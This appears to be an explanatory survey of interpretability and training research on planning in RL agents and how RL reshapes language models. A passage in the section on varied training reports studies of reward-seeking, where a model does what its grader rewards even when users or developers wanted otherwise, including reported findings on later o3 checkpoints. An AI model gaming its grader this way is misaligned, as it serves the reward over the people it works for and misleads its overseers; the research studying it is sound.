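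### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents in the following studies learned by model-free RL, which means they trained without being given a model that predicts the results of their actions. They also had no search algorithm to guide them or to imitate. They received a small penalty for every step and rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level.

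Their network uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Agents of this kind solve more levels if they get extra steps to compute before moving. This suggests planning, but behaviour alone can't show what the network computes in the extra time.

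In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet did far better than a probe on the raw input. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

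When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate with the extra ticks. In some levels, a route first ran into an obstacle and then changed, or a box switched to a different target. They take these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. Evaluation is the least certain of the three conditions because their evidence for it comes mainly from examples.

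The evidence that plans influence behaviour is stronger. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then added the probe's vectors to the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and point the first step towards the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for these edits and for a control that used random vectors of similar size.

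| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded fairly often, and their results varied widely, perhaps because almost any large disturbance can divert an agent from the short route. The probe's vectors still did much better in every layer. The decoded plan also changed to the long route after the edit, which suggests the agent was following a new plan and not just reacting to noise.

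### Where the network stores a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read the plans of another agent of the same design without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one activation for every square of the board. Many of these channels each represent one direction. A high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it down.

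The researchers counted 59 of these path channels, which store routes for boxes, the agent, or both. To test them, they erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

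Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the more distant future. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box must move to the right across a square and another must later move down from it, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first is finished.

Taufeeque and colleagues then looked at the kernels, the small filters that connect one channel to another. One group extends a path in a straight line, and another, weaker group turns it. Each kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so paths grow one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent learned from rewards alone to encode in these kernels where a box ends up after a push, which is part of what a model of the game would contain.

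### One small plan, step by step

The following level simplifies one that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed. The box is on square A and the target is square I. Square E is a wall, and there are also walls below the bottom row and to the right of the last column. The squares above and to the left are free, so the agent has room to push.

| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E (wall) | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

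The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Suppose the network has just one channel for "down" and one for "right".

1. Kernels that respond to the box activate both "down" and "right" at A. Kernels that respond to the target activate "right" at H and "down" at F, because a push from either square would put a box on I.
2. A box pushed down from A would land on D, so the forward kernel for "down" activates "down" at D. Working back from the target, the backward kernel for "right" activates "right" at G. On the other route, "right" spreads from A to B, and "down" spreads from F to C.
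3. The path from A would continue down from G, but the wall below adds a negative value to "down" at G. A turning kernel strengthens "right" there instead, and the two halves of the route join. The halves of the other route join at C in the same way.
4. Both directions are now active at A. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.
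5. The losing route fades as the extension kernels spread the result along it.
6. Channels for the agent's own movement copy the winning route, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above the box to push it down. Other channels pick out the next move at the agent's position and pass it to the output.

A small calculation shows how a tie can break in step 4. In the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. Suppose both start at 0.50. At each update, "down" becomes 1.3 times its old value minus half of "right", while "right" becomes 1.2 times its old value minus half of "down". (These numbers are only for illustration, and the real network also limits how large the activations can get.)

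| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.39 | −0.06 |

After four updates, only "down" is still positive. In the actual level, the network settled on one direction for the box during the agent's second step. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting "down" and "right" in a similar level, both routes stayed active, as expected under this account.

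The same kernels let the network abandon a path that reaches a dead end. In a larger level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the path and weakened it until another route replaced it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at that wall to be positive, the path didn't weaken, and the network's final plan went through the wall.

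### A learned algorithm or many heuristics

Jenner and colleagues begin with the possibility that a network may play well by combining many simple rules about the current position instead of planning. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking two pieces is usually good, without computing what happens next. With enough such rules, its moves might look planned. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method.

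Some of the evidence from Leela fits both look-ahead and a memorised rule. A memorised rule for the knight sacrifice on g6 would also have to check whether a rook can reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt either one. A probe might predict the third move because h4 is an obviously good square for the rook. The probe's low score on a random network doesn't rule this out.

The experiments on links between squares are harder to explain this way. Cutting links did serious damage only when they were for the right type of piece. The head in layer 12 carries information from later moves back to the first, and it does this for the same pattern at different distances into the future. Even a rule is a form of look-ahead if it computes what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached and uses the result to choose an earlier move.

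Leela's procedure still falls well short of a general search. Cruz found that different heads matter for different kinds of puzzle, and that the most important one works mainly when checkmate is near, as one would expect from several specialised routines. Cruz concludes that the tests can't show whether Leela plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way. Nobody has described the procedure in enough detail to predict when it will fail.

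The case for an algorithm is much stronger in Sokoban, because Taufeeque and colleagues read the procedure from the weights and used it to predict the effect of changing those weights. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and it failed on some much larger levels because the path activations faded with distance. If the kernels extend paths, strengthening them should help on these levels. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the agent solve one such level, which was 40 by 40. Rules memorised from small boards would have no obvious reason to improve in this way. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for that level got stuck in a loop.

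Other Sokoban results are weaker evidence than the kernels and the backtracking experiment, which show how the network builds its plan. Bush and colleagues found that agents began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the same point in training as their plans became easy to decode, but both changes could simply be signs that the agent was improving overall. Editing a plan shows that the agent follows it, but the plan could have come from heuristics.

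Even this agent relies partly on heuristics. Moving it by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes its plan for no good reason, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch between boxes. It has no explicit measure of a route's length, but it usually picks the shortest route because short paths connect first. When the researchers started it with two partly finished paths, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one.

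Conventional search programs also use heuristics to decide which options to explore, so a network can contain both search and heuristics. The Sokoban agent has a real planning procedure and uses some crude rules to choose between paths. Leela's look-ahead is one of many influences on its moves, and in the forgotten puzzles the others outweigh it.

The network's design probably made planning easier to learn in Sokoban. Once training finds a kernel that extends a path by one step, convolution applies it across the whole board, and each tick applies it again. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more agents with different random starting weights, but all had this design. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary convolutional network, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it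 an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

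## How much of the structure is owed to search, feedback and varied training

The Sokoban agents learned to plan from rewards alone. AlphaZero's network had more help: a search corrected its choices at every move, every game ended in a result, and its opponent always matched it in strength. RL on a language model rarely provides any of these in the same form, so it matters how much of AlphaZero's internal structure depended on them.

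### Search as a teacher

AlphaZero's policy head learns by imitating a stronger version of itself. Suppose it gives a knight capture a probability of only 5%, because similar captures usually lose the knight to a recapture. The network may fail to detect that in this position the recapturing piece can't legally move, because it is shielding its own king. The search plays the capture out under the exact rules, finds no recapture, and uses most of its remaining simulations on that move. The search's visit counts become the training target, so the next update raises the capture's probability.

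A target like this covers every legal move in the position, including the ones AlphaZero didn't play. It also applies to that position alone, so learning from it doesn't require working out which of 80 moves decided the game. The targets remain useful as long as the network plays better with search than without it.

R1-Zero's training has a crude counterpart to AlphaZero's search. The model writes 16 answers and training reinforces the better ones, so it also learns from something better than its average attempt. But this method compares only whole answers. If a 1,000-token answer is correct, every token in it is reinforced equally, including those in any wrong steps. Searching within an answer would require a good estimate of how an unfinished answer will turn out. AlphaZero's value head learns to make such estimates from millions of finished games, and the rules determine exactly which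 position each move leads to. Formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step, come closer to these conditions than most uses of language do.

### Search first, network later

Lovering and colleagues used Hex to study whether knowledge passes from the search to the network. They examined 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent that Andy Jones had trained on a 9 by 9 board. They looked for nine concepts, all patterns that teachers show to new players. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe. Other patterns connect a piece to the edge or involve ladders like those in Go. There are also dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

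For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. To show the concept, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. The boards without the concept had similar pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. The researchers then used a separate linear probe for each layer to tell the two kinds apart, with the scrambled boards described earlier as a control.

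Lovering and colleagues ran behavioural tests on both the search and the policy head by itself, using 100 boards per concept. On each board, the pattern was the last link in a chain across the board, and the opponent was also about to complete a chain. In a bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent wins if it takes the other and loses if it doesn't.

The search began to pass the tests before the policy head did. Performance on the tests started to improve about halfway through training, and performance on the probes improved later still. Lovering and colleagues counted a score as improving once it was 5% above its starting level. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect. They conclude that the search discovers the concepts and that the network learns them as it trains to match the search.

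The first half of that conclusion may credit the search with too much. In a bridge test, very little calculation is needed to see that one reply wins and the others lose, so a search can pass without anything that deserves to be called a concept. The order does show that the search was producing the right moves before the network could, which is necessary for the search to be useful in training it. The study can't show that the network needed the search, since it did not include an agent trained without one. The later improvement of the probes is also hard to interpret, because 5% on a test of play isn't comparable to 5% on a probe, and both kinds of score levelled off near the end of training.

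The layers differed too, with the final layers best representing patterns that were already connected to both edges and would win the game at once, and the middle layers best representing isolated patterns that might help later. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same arrangement. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a winning connection takes more layers to detect because it depends on the whole board, or that it is represented near the output because it directly determines the next move. The second explanation fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero's later blocks mainly select moves.

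The agent never fully mastered dead cells. At the end of training, it still filled these useless cells in 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues think it has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the move doesn't change the outcome. A player who is already winning gets the same result either way, so the game results and the search do little to teach the network to recognize dead cells, even though a person learning Hex might find them important.

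Jones's network also had less built-in structure than the chess network. It received the board as a flat list of cells, with no indication of which cells were neighbours. To see whether it had learned this, the researchers found which cells had the most similar first-layer weights to each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, these were nearly always the cell's real neighbours. The network began to learn the layout only after its play on the behavioural tests had started to improve. AlphaZero's method can therefore build useful knowledge without a grid-shaped network, at least on a small board.

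### Structure without search

Networks can learn to plan without search, as the Sokoban agents did. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, agents of this design rival MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and searches with it. The agents also solve 4.7% more levels if they see the first position ten times before they have to move.

The evidence that these agents use their plans is at least as direct as any evidence from AlphaZero. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that store box routes to try to change the agent's next action. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the channels for the agent's own route worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

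The design of the Sokoban agents may have made up for their lack of search, since running the same layers repeatedly lets their network extend a plan bit by bit. A language model that writes out its reasoning also gets repeated computation, because each new token can build on the ones before it. It might therefore learn search-like procedures from RL without an external search to copy. But the Sokoban agents also had the advantage of a reward for each box, not just for finishing the level.

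### The cold start in numbers

RL needs an occasional success to get started. Random play produces some wins in chess, and it produces a winner in every game of Hex because Hex can't end in a tie.

The odds are far worse for a language model with random weights. Suppose it chooses from 50,000 tokens with equal probability, and the only correct answer is a particular sequence of three tokens. Its chance of writing that sequence is

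(1/50,000)³ = 1 in 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a million attempts per second, the first correct answer would take about four years on average. For a sequence of ten tokens, the chance that an attempt is correct is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, too low for any realistic amount of computing power to overcome.

Until then, group-based training like R1-Zero's would stand still, because every answer in every group would be wrong.

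The calculation assumes that only one answer is acceptable and that the model could write anything. If the model had to answer with three digits, it would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and RL could easily start from random weights. The difficulty of a cold start depends on how many choices separate the system from its first reward. That number is enormous for language, but a designer can reduce it by starting with very small tasks.

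A recent result in Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, shows how far RL can get from an easy start. Players gather materials, make tools and fight their way down through a dungeon. Each of the 67 achievements earns a reward the first time a player unlocks it in an episode. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, first ran a network with random weights for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. The network placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%, but never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

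Cornelisse then trained an agent from scratch for 20 billion steps, without search or human examples. It earned 71% of the maximum reward and reached the sixth dungeon level. Easy achievements made harder ones possible, as when collecting wood allowed the agent to build a pickaxe. A graded series of rewards can apparently partly replace the equally strong opponent that AlphaZero trains against.

The figure of 53 overstates the gap a little. An event that never happens in 1,000 episodes could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%, so even a random player might reach some of these achievements in 20 billion steps. Cornelisse also measured only how well the agent plays, so nobody knows whether its network contains plans like those in Sokoban.

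Nothing comparable leads by small steps from random tokens to a mathematical proof, so developers rely on pretraining instead.

### How much a reward can teach

Even after a model starts to succeed, a pass-or-fail reward tells it little. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

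H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per answer. At p = 0.01, this is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. Failure is what one would expect from such a model, so learning that it has failed again adds almost nothing. The table also gives the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones, which group-based training needs.

| Success rate | Bits per answer | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
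|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 0.0016% |

Pretraining provides far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. To an untrained model that considers 50,000 tokens equally likely, each actual token carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. This number falls as the model learns to predict text. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, each token carries 3 bits, and a 1,000-token passage carries 3,000. A pass-or-fail reward for an answer of the same length carries at most 1 bit. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries only about 0.08 bits on average, and the passage carries about 37,000 times as much.

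AlphaZero's search targets fall in between. In the three-move example from the account of AlphaZero's training, the cross-entropy was 1.41 nats and its minimum was 0.70. The difference, about 1 bit, measures how far the network's move probabilities were from the search's. If the gap were the same at each of 80 positions in a game, the search would provide about 80 bits. The result of the game (win, draw or loss) adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

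These counts can mislead because bits don't measure usefulness. Many of the bits in a text concern names, spellings and phrasing, while a single grade might show that a whole method of proof works. The program computes search targets from the network and the rules, without observing anything new. The results of all 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess training would fit in about 9 megabytes. Search turned those results and the rules into the detailed targets that made the network superhuman. Computation can make up for sparse rewards when an exact simulator exists.

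The counts also don't set a limit on what RL can eventually achieve. If pretraining uses 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, matching those 30 trillion bits would take at least 30 trillion graded answers. Replacing one mechanism should require far less information than that, though nobody knows how much. Developers can also make feedback richer by grading individual steps or by using tasks with intermediate rewards.

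The low rate of feedback, less than one bit per answer, suggests that a model should first improve by choosing better among the methods it already has. One bit is enough to choose between two existing methods, while specifying a new one takes many. Whether the model later builds new methods depends partly on how much RL follows and partly on the kind of problems used in training.

### What varied training favours

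*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) was one of the earlier attempts to connect variety in training with internal structure. It used CoinRun, a simple platform game with program-generated levels, in which the agent has to avoid enemies and traps and collect a coin. Hilton and colleagues identified features in an agent's network that respond to particular objects in the game. To test this interpretation causally, they edited the network to make new agents that should overlook certain hazards, then checked which hazards those agents failed to avoid.

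Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis is that RL agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorise what to do in each one, but one that keeps meeting new levels needs to recognise enemies and traps wherever they appear. Hilton and colleagues supported the hypothesis by relating agents' interpretability to how well the agents generalised. However, a network trained on little variety could still contain useful structure that people fail to recognise.

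Training also has to vary the right things. If the coin is always at the far right of the level during training, an agent can learn to run to the right and then ignore a coin placed elsewhere. KataGo has a similar problem, since it trained on an enormous variety of Go positions but very few with large rings.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for studying which strategies spread through a language model during varied RL. It divides the change in a trait, which could be any measurable tendency such as a way of reasoning, into the training pressures behind it. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers are mainly concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward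 and acts accordingly. This could earn high rewards in almost any environment, whether or not the model does what the developers wanted.

A simpler model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain the prediction. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice in one environment can improve skills in others. Suppose a unit of practice improves both a general strategy and a narrow one by 1 point in the environment where it happens. In every other environment, the general strategy gains 0.1 points and the narrow one 0.01. With one environment, neither has an advantage. If training spreads the same unit of practice over 101 environments, the general strategy gains (1 + 100 × 0.1)/101, or about 0.11 points, in each, while the narrow one gains (1 + 100 × 0.01)/101, or about 0.02.

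In simulations of the fuller model, reward-seeking took over even when it was rare at the start, as long as training included enough different environments. The rarer it was, the more environments this required. The result depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking model do that task. Reward-seeking must also give an advantage in skill on average and transfer at least as well as the alternatives.

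The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run were more likely to do what their grader would reward when that differed from what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say whether the variety of their training explains the different results.

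Varied training favours broad strategies, whether they are new or came from pretraining. One reader of *Physics of RL* commented that arithmetic also works in many environments. Pretraining covers a huge range of text, so many of the mechanisms it builds are probably broad already, and varied RL could spread them more widely instead of replacing them. New mechanisms would be most likely to form where pretraining left only a collection of narrow tricks and one general method would earn more reward.

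A model's existing habits also determine what selection can work on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, which covers selection alone, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(r, z)/r̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has a given trait and 0 if it doesn't, z̄ is the share of answers with the trait, r is the reward, and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.032, so the trait's share rises by 0.032/0.44, or about 7 percentage points.

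The share rises even if restating the question doesn't help and only tends to accompany careful work. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They adapted the equation to language models trained with a group-based method, and its estimates closely matched the changes they measured. But if no answers have the trait, the covariance is zero and selection has nothing to increase. New traits have to come from elsewhere, such as the side effects of an update that reinforced something else.

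### After the cold start

Once pretraining has solved the cold start, a better mechanism could in principle still replace the one that earned the first rewards, but it is unclear how long this would take.

Consider a model that has two ways to solve a problem. The old way, from pretraining, earns an average reward of 0.9, and a new way earns 1.0. If the model uses the new way with probability p, a basic RL update on average changes its log odds by

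η · p(1 − p) · (1.0 − 0.9)

where η is the size of the update. The factor p appears because the model can learn about the new way only when it tries it. With η = 1, the new way takes about 130 updates to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 10%. From 1% it takes about 1,100, and from 0.01% about 100,000. The better method always wins in the end, but the waiting time grows almost in proportion to how rare the method is at the start.

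On this calculation, very large amounts of RL could produce changes that smaller amounts give no sign of, since a hundred times as much training would bring in methods roughly a hundred times as rare. But the calculation assumes that the old way stays at 0.9 while the new one spreads. The old way is likely to improve, because it gets nearly all the practice at first. If it reaches 1.0, the new way loses its advantage and the change stops. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls a related pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL can direct different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, and that choosing among strategies sometimes contributes more than improving them.

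Group-based RL also puts no pressure on a pretrained mechanism to change on problems it always solves. A group of 16 answers produces no update if all are correct or all are wrong, and at a success rate of 99% only 15% of groups contain both correct and wrong answers. AlphaZero rarely faced this situation, because its opponent improved whenever AlphaZero did. To keep similar pressure on a language model, developers would have to keep supplying harder problems or reward something besides correctness, such as reaching the answer in fewer steps.

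A mechanism could lose its role in a network without disappearing. In AlphaZero, probes could still detect imbalance (the bonus for combinations such as the bishop pair) after its weight in the network's evaluations had dropped to about zero. Traces of pretraining could similarly persist in a language model long after it has stopped relying on them.

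## Systems trained with and without human data

Some game-playing systems, like language models, first learned to imitate people and were then trained with RL. Others learned similar games through RL alone, starting from random weights. Comparing the two groups shows fairly clearly what human examples contribute to performance. It shows much less about how RL changes the mechanisms learned from those examples, because hardly anyone has studied the internals of both kinds of network.

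### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, began with human data. Its policy network learned to predict expert moves from human games and then improved through RL, while a separate value network learned to predict the winner. In March 2016, a version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop much like AlphaZero's, with 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips in that match, compared with 48 for AlphaGo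 Lee.

DeepMind (2017) said the new technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match can't establish that, because the two programs also had different networks. To measure the effect of network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutions to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero, which had a larger network and trained for 40 days, was 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee. These figures come from different tournaments and can't simply be added together, but the network's design probably explains much of the gap.

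For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict moves from games on a public Go server, then tested it and AlphaGo Zero's own network on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
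| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught network predicted human moves less well, yet with search it was beating its human-trained twin within the first 24 hours of training. These results are compatible because the networks had different targets. When professionals usually choose a good move that isn't the best one, a network that copies them gains accuracy and loses strength. (The text of the paper says the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win, but the published errors show the opposite.)

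Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", but the difference shouldn't be overstated. A network that had never seen a human game still chose the same move as the professional in about half of all positions. The larger network, trained for much longer, matched slightly more, so further self-play did not obviously make its moves less like human ones.

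The experiment can't show whether RL replaces mechanisms learned from human data, mainly because the human-trained network never went through RL. It compares imitation alone with RL alone, in two networks that each started from random weights, so AlphaGo Zero had no human-derived mechanisms for RL to overwrite.

AlphaGo Master comes closer to providing a test. It used the same network design, RL algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to the final AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The human start may have held RL back even after long training, but AlphaGo Master also kept handcrafted input features and rollouts (quick simulated games used to evaluate positions), either of which could have weakened it. No one compared the two networks' internals. AlphaGo Master could have replaced everything it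 learned from people and still lost because of the handcrafted features or rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero's training shows that a network can develop a human habit through self-play and later drop it. After 47 hours, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was one common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. By contrast, AlphaZero's early preferences between two replies in the Berlin defence persisted, probably because neither won more games.

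### AlphaStar's human start

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, depended much more heavily on human data. In StarCraft, players build an economy and command an army in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why self-play struggles to discover new strategies in the game. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so RL discourages the first steps toward using them well. To discover that aircraft are useful, the agent would have to carry out a long and precise sequence of actions by chance.

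AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of RL, it was better than 99.8% of them. Human data had three roles:

- It set the weights from which RL started.
- RL penalised the agent for straying from the action probabilities of the imitation-trained policy.
- In some games, the agent earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings.

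The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With the imitation-trained policy π_h first and the current policy π second, it is

KL(π_h ‖ π) = Σ π_h(a) ln[π_h(a)/π(a)]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose the imitation-trained policy builds ground units with probability 0.9 and aircraft with probability 0.1. If RL reduces the probability of aircraft to 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14. If RL reduces it to 0.001, the penalty rises to about 0.37. The penalty keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so the agent has a reason to keep trying aircraft occasionally even while ground units win more games.

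Vinyals and colleagues removed these uses of human data one at a time in a smaller experiment limited to one map and one pair of opposing sides. In the ratings below, a bot that does nothing has 0 and the game's "very easy" bot has 418.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
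| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data never reached the level of the very easy bot. More surprisingly, starting from imitation of human play was not enough by itself. RL added only 84 points to imitation when there was no penalty for departing from human play, and the penalty added another 380. Staying close to human play evidently helped the agent learn, probably by keeping more strategies available for RL to improve. This complicates the view that human data mainly holds RL back, because when exploration is hard, an agent that is free to abandon human behaviour may abandon strategies it would need later.

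The experiment had a limited budget of 10¹⁰ steps, so it doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. It also can't show whether human-derived mechanisms would survive if RL were free to discard them, because a penalty constantly pushed the best agents to keep acting like people. The main training run periodically reset some of their opponents to the imitation-trained weights. The penalty applied only to action probabilities, so the network could have kept human-like behaviour while rebuilding the computation behind it, but Vinyals and colleagues did not compare the network's internals before and after RL.

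### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

Human data mainly affects how quickly a system learns to win in Go and StarCraft, but in Diplomacy it can also determine what counts as good play. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so success depends on guessing who will support whom. Most self-play research on the game uses a version without messages between players.

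In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides start with equal chances, there is a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. A system that approaches it through self-play doesn't need to know how people play. With seven players there is no such guarantee. Several styles of play may each be stable, but only as long as the other players follow the same one, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone else does it too.

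*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human data and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. An agent trained from scratch on the full game settled on a way of playing that was incompatible with agents whose training started with human games. A later agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, much as AlphaStar did. In a 2022 tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third by Elo rating.

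More self-play wouldn't necessarily have solved DORA's problem, because its games contained no information about which conventions people follow. Words are conventions too. Nothing about a dog makes "dog" a better word for it than "chien", so a system can learn the word only from people or their texts. If its reward depends on people understanding it, RL puts pressure on the system to keep what it learned about their language. That pressure is weaker when a program checks only the final answer.

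### Codes that agents invent

Researchers have also let agents develop their own means of communication. In an experiment by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017), one agent sees two pictures and knows which is the target. It sends a symbol to a second agent, which sees the pictures and has to guess which one is the target. Both earn a reward if the guess is right. The symbols mean nothing at first, but the agents learn to use them to identify the target.

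The resulting codes can be very unlike human language. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that agents playing this game formed internal representations of the pictures that matched each other closely but did not capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. The agents told the pictures apart by some other visual difference. Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) found that agents tended to use their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas people tend to use short words for common things.

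Kottur and colleagues (2017) showed that agents can have little reason to develop anything like grammar. Their agents talked about objects with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. Describing each property separately takes only 12 words, but with a large enough vocabulary, an agent can give each object its own symbol and earn just as much reward. The agents began to combine words for separate properties only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

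These codes serve one narrow task and are far from a language in which someone could write a proof or explain a mistake. They don't show that RL could never produce such a language, but rewarding success alone favours any code that works. A language model starts with a code that already works and that people can read. RL creates no particular pressure to replace that code, but little pressure to keep the parts that don't affect the reward.

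### ZeroHero: imitation and then RL in small agents

Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, trained small language agents with up to 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), starting from random weights. "From scratch" means something different here than it does for AlphaZero, because each agent learned to imitate the successful attempts of a much larger language model before it went through RL. The agents therefore received some human knowledge indirectly, since the larger model had learned from text.

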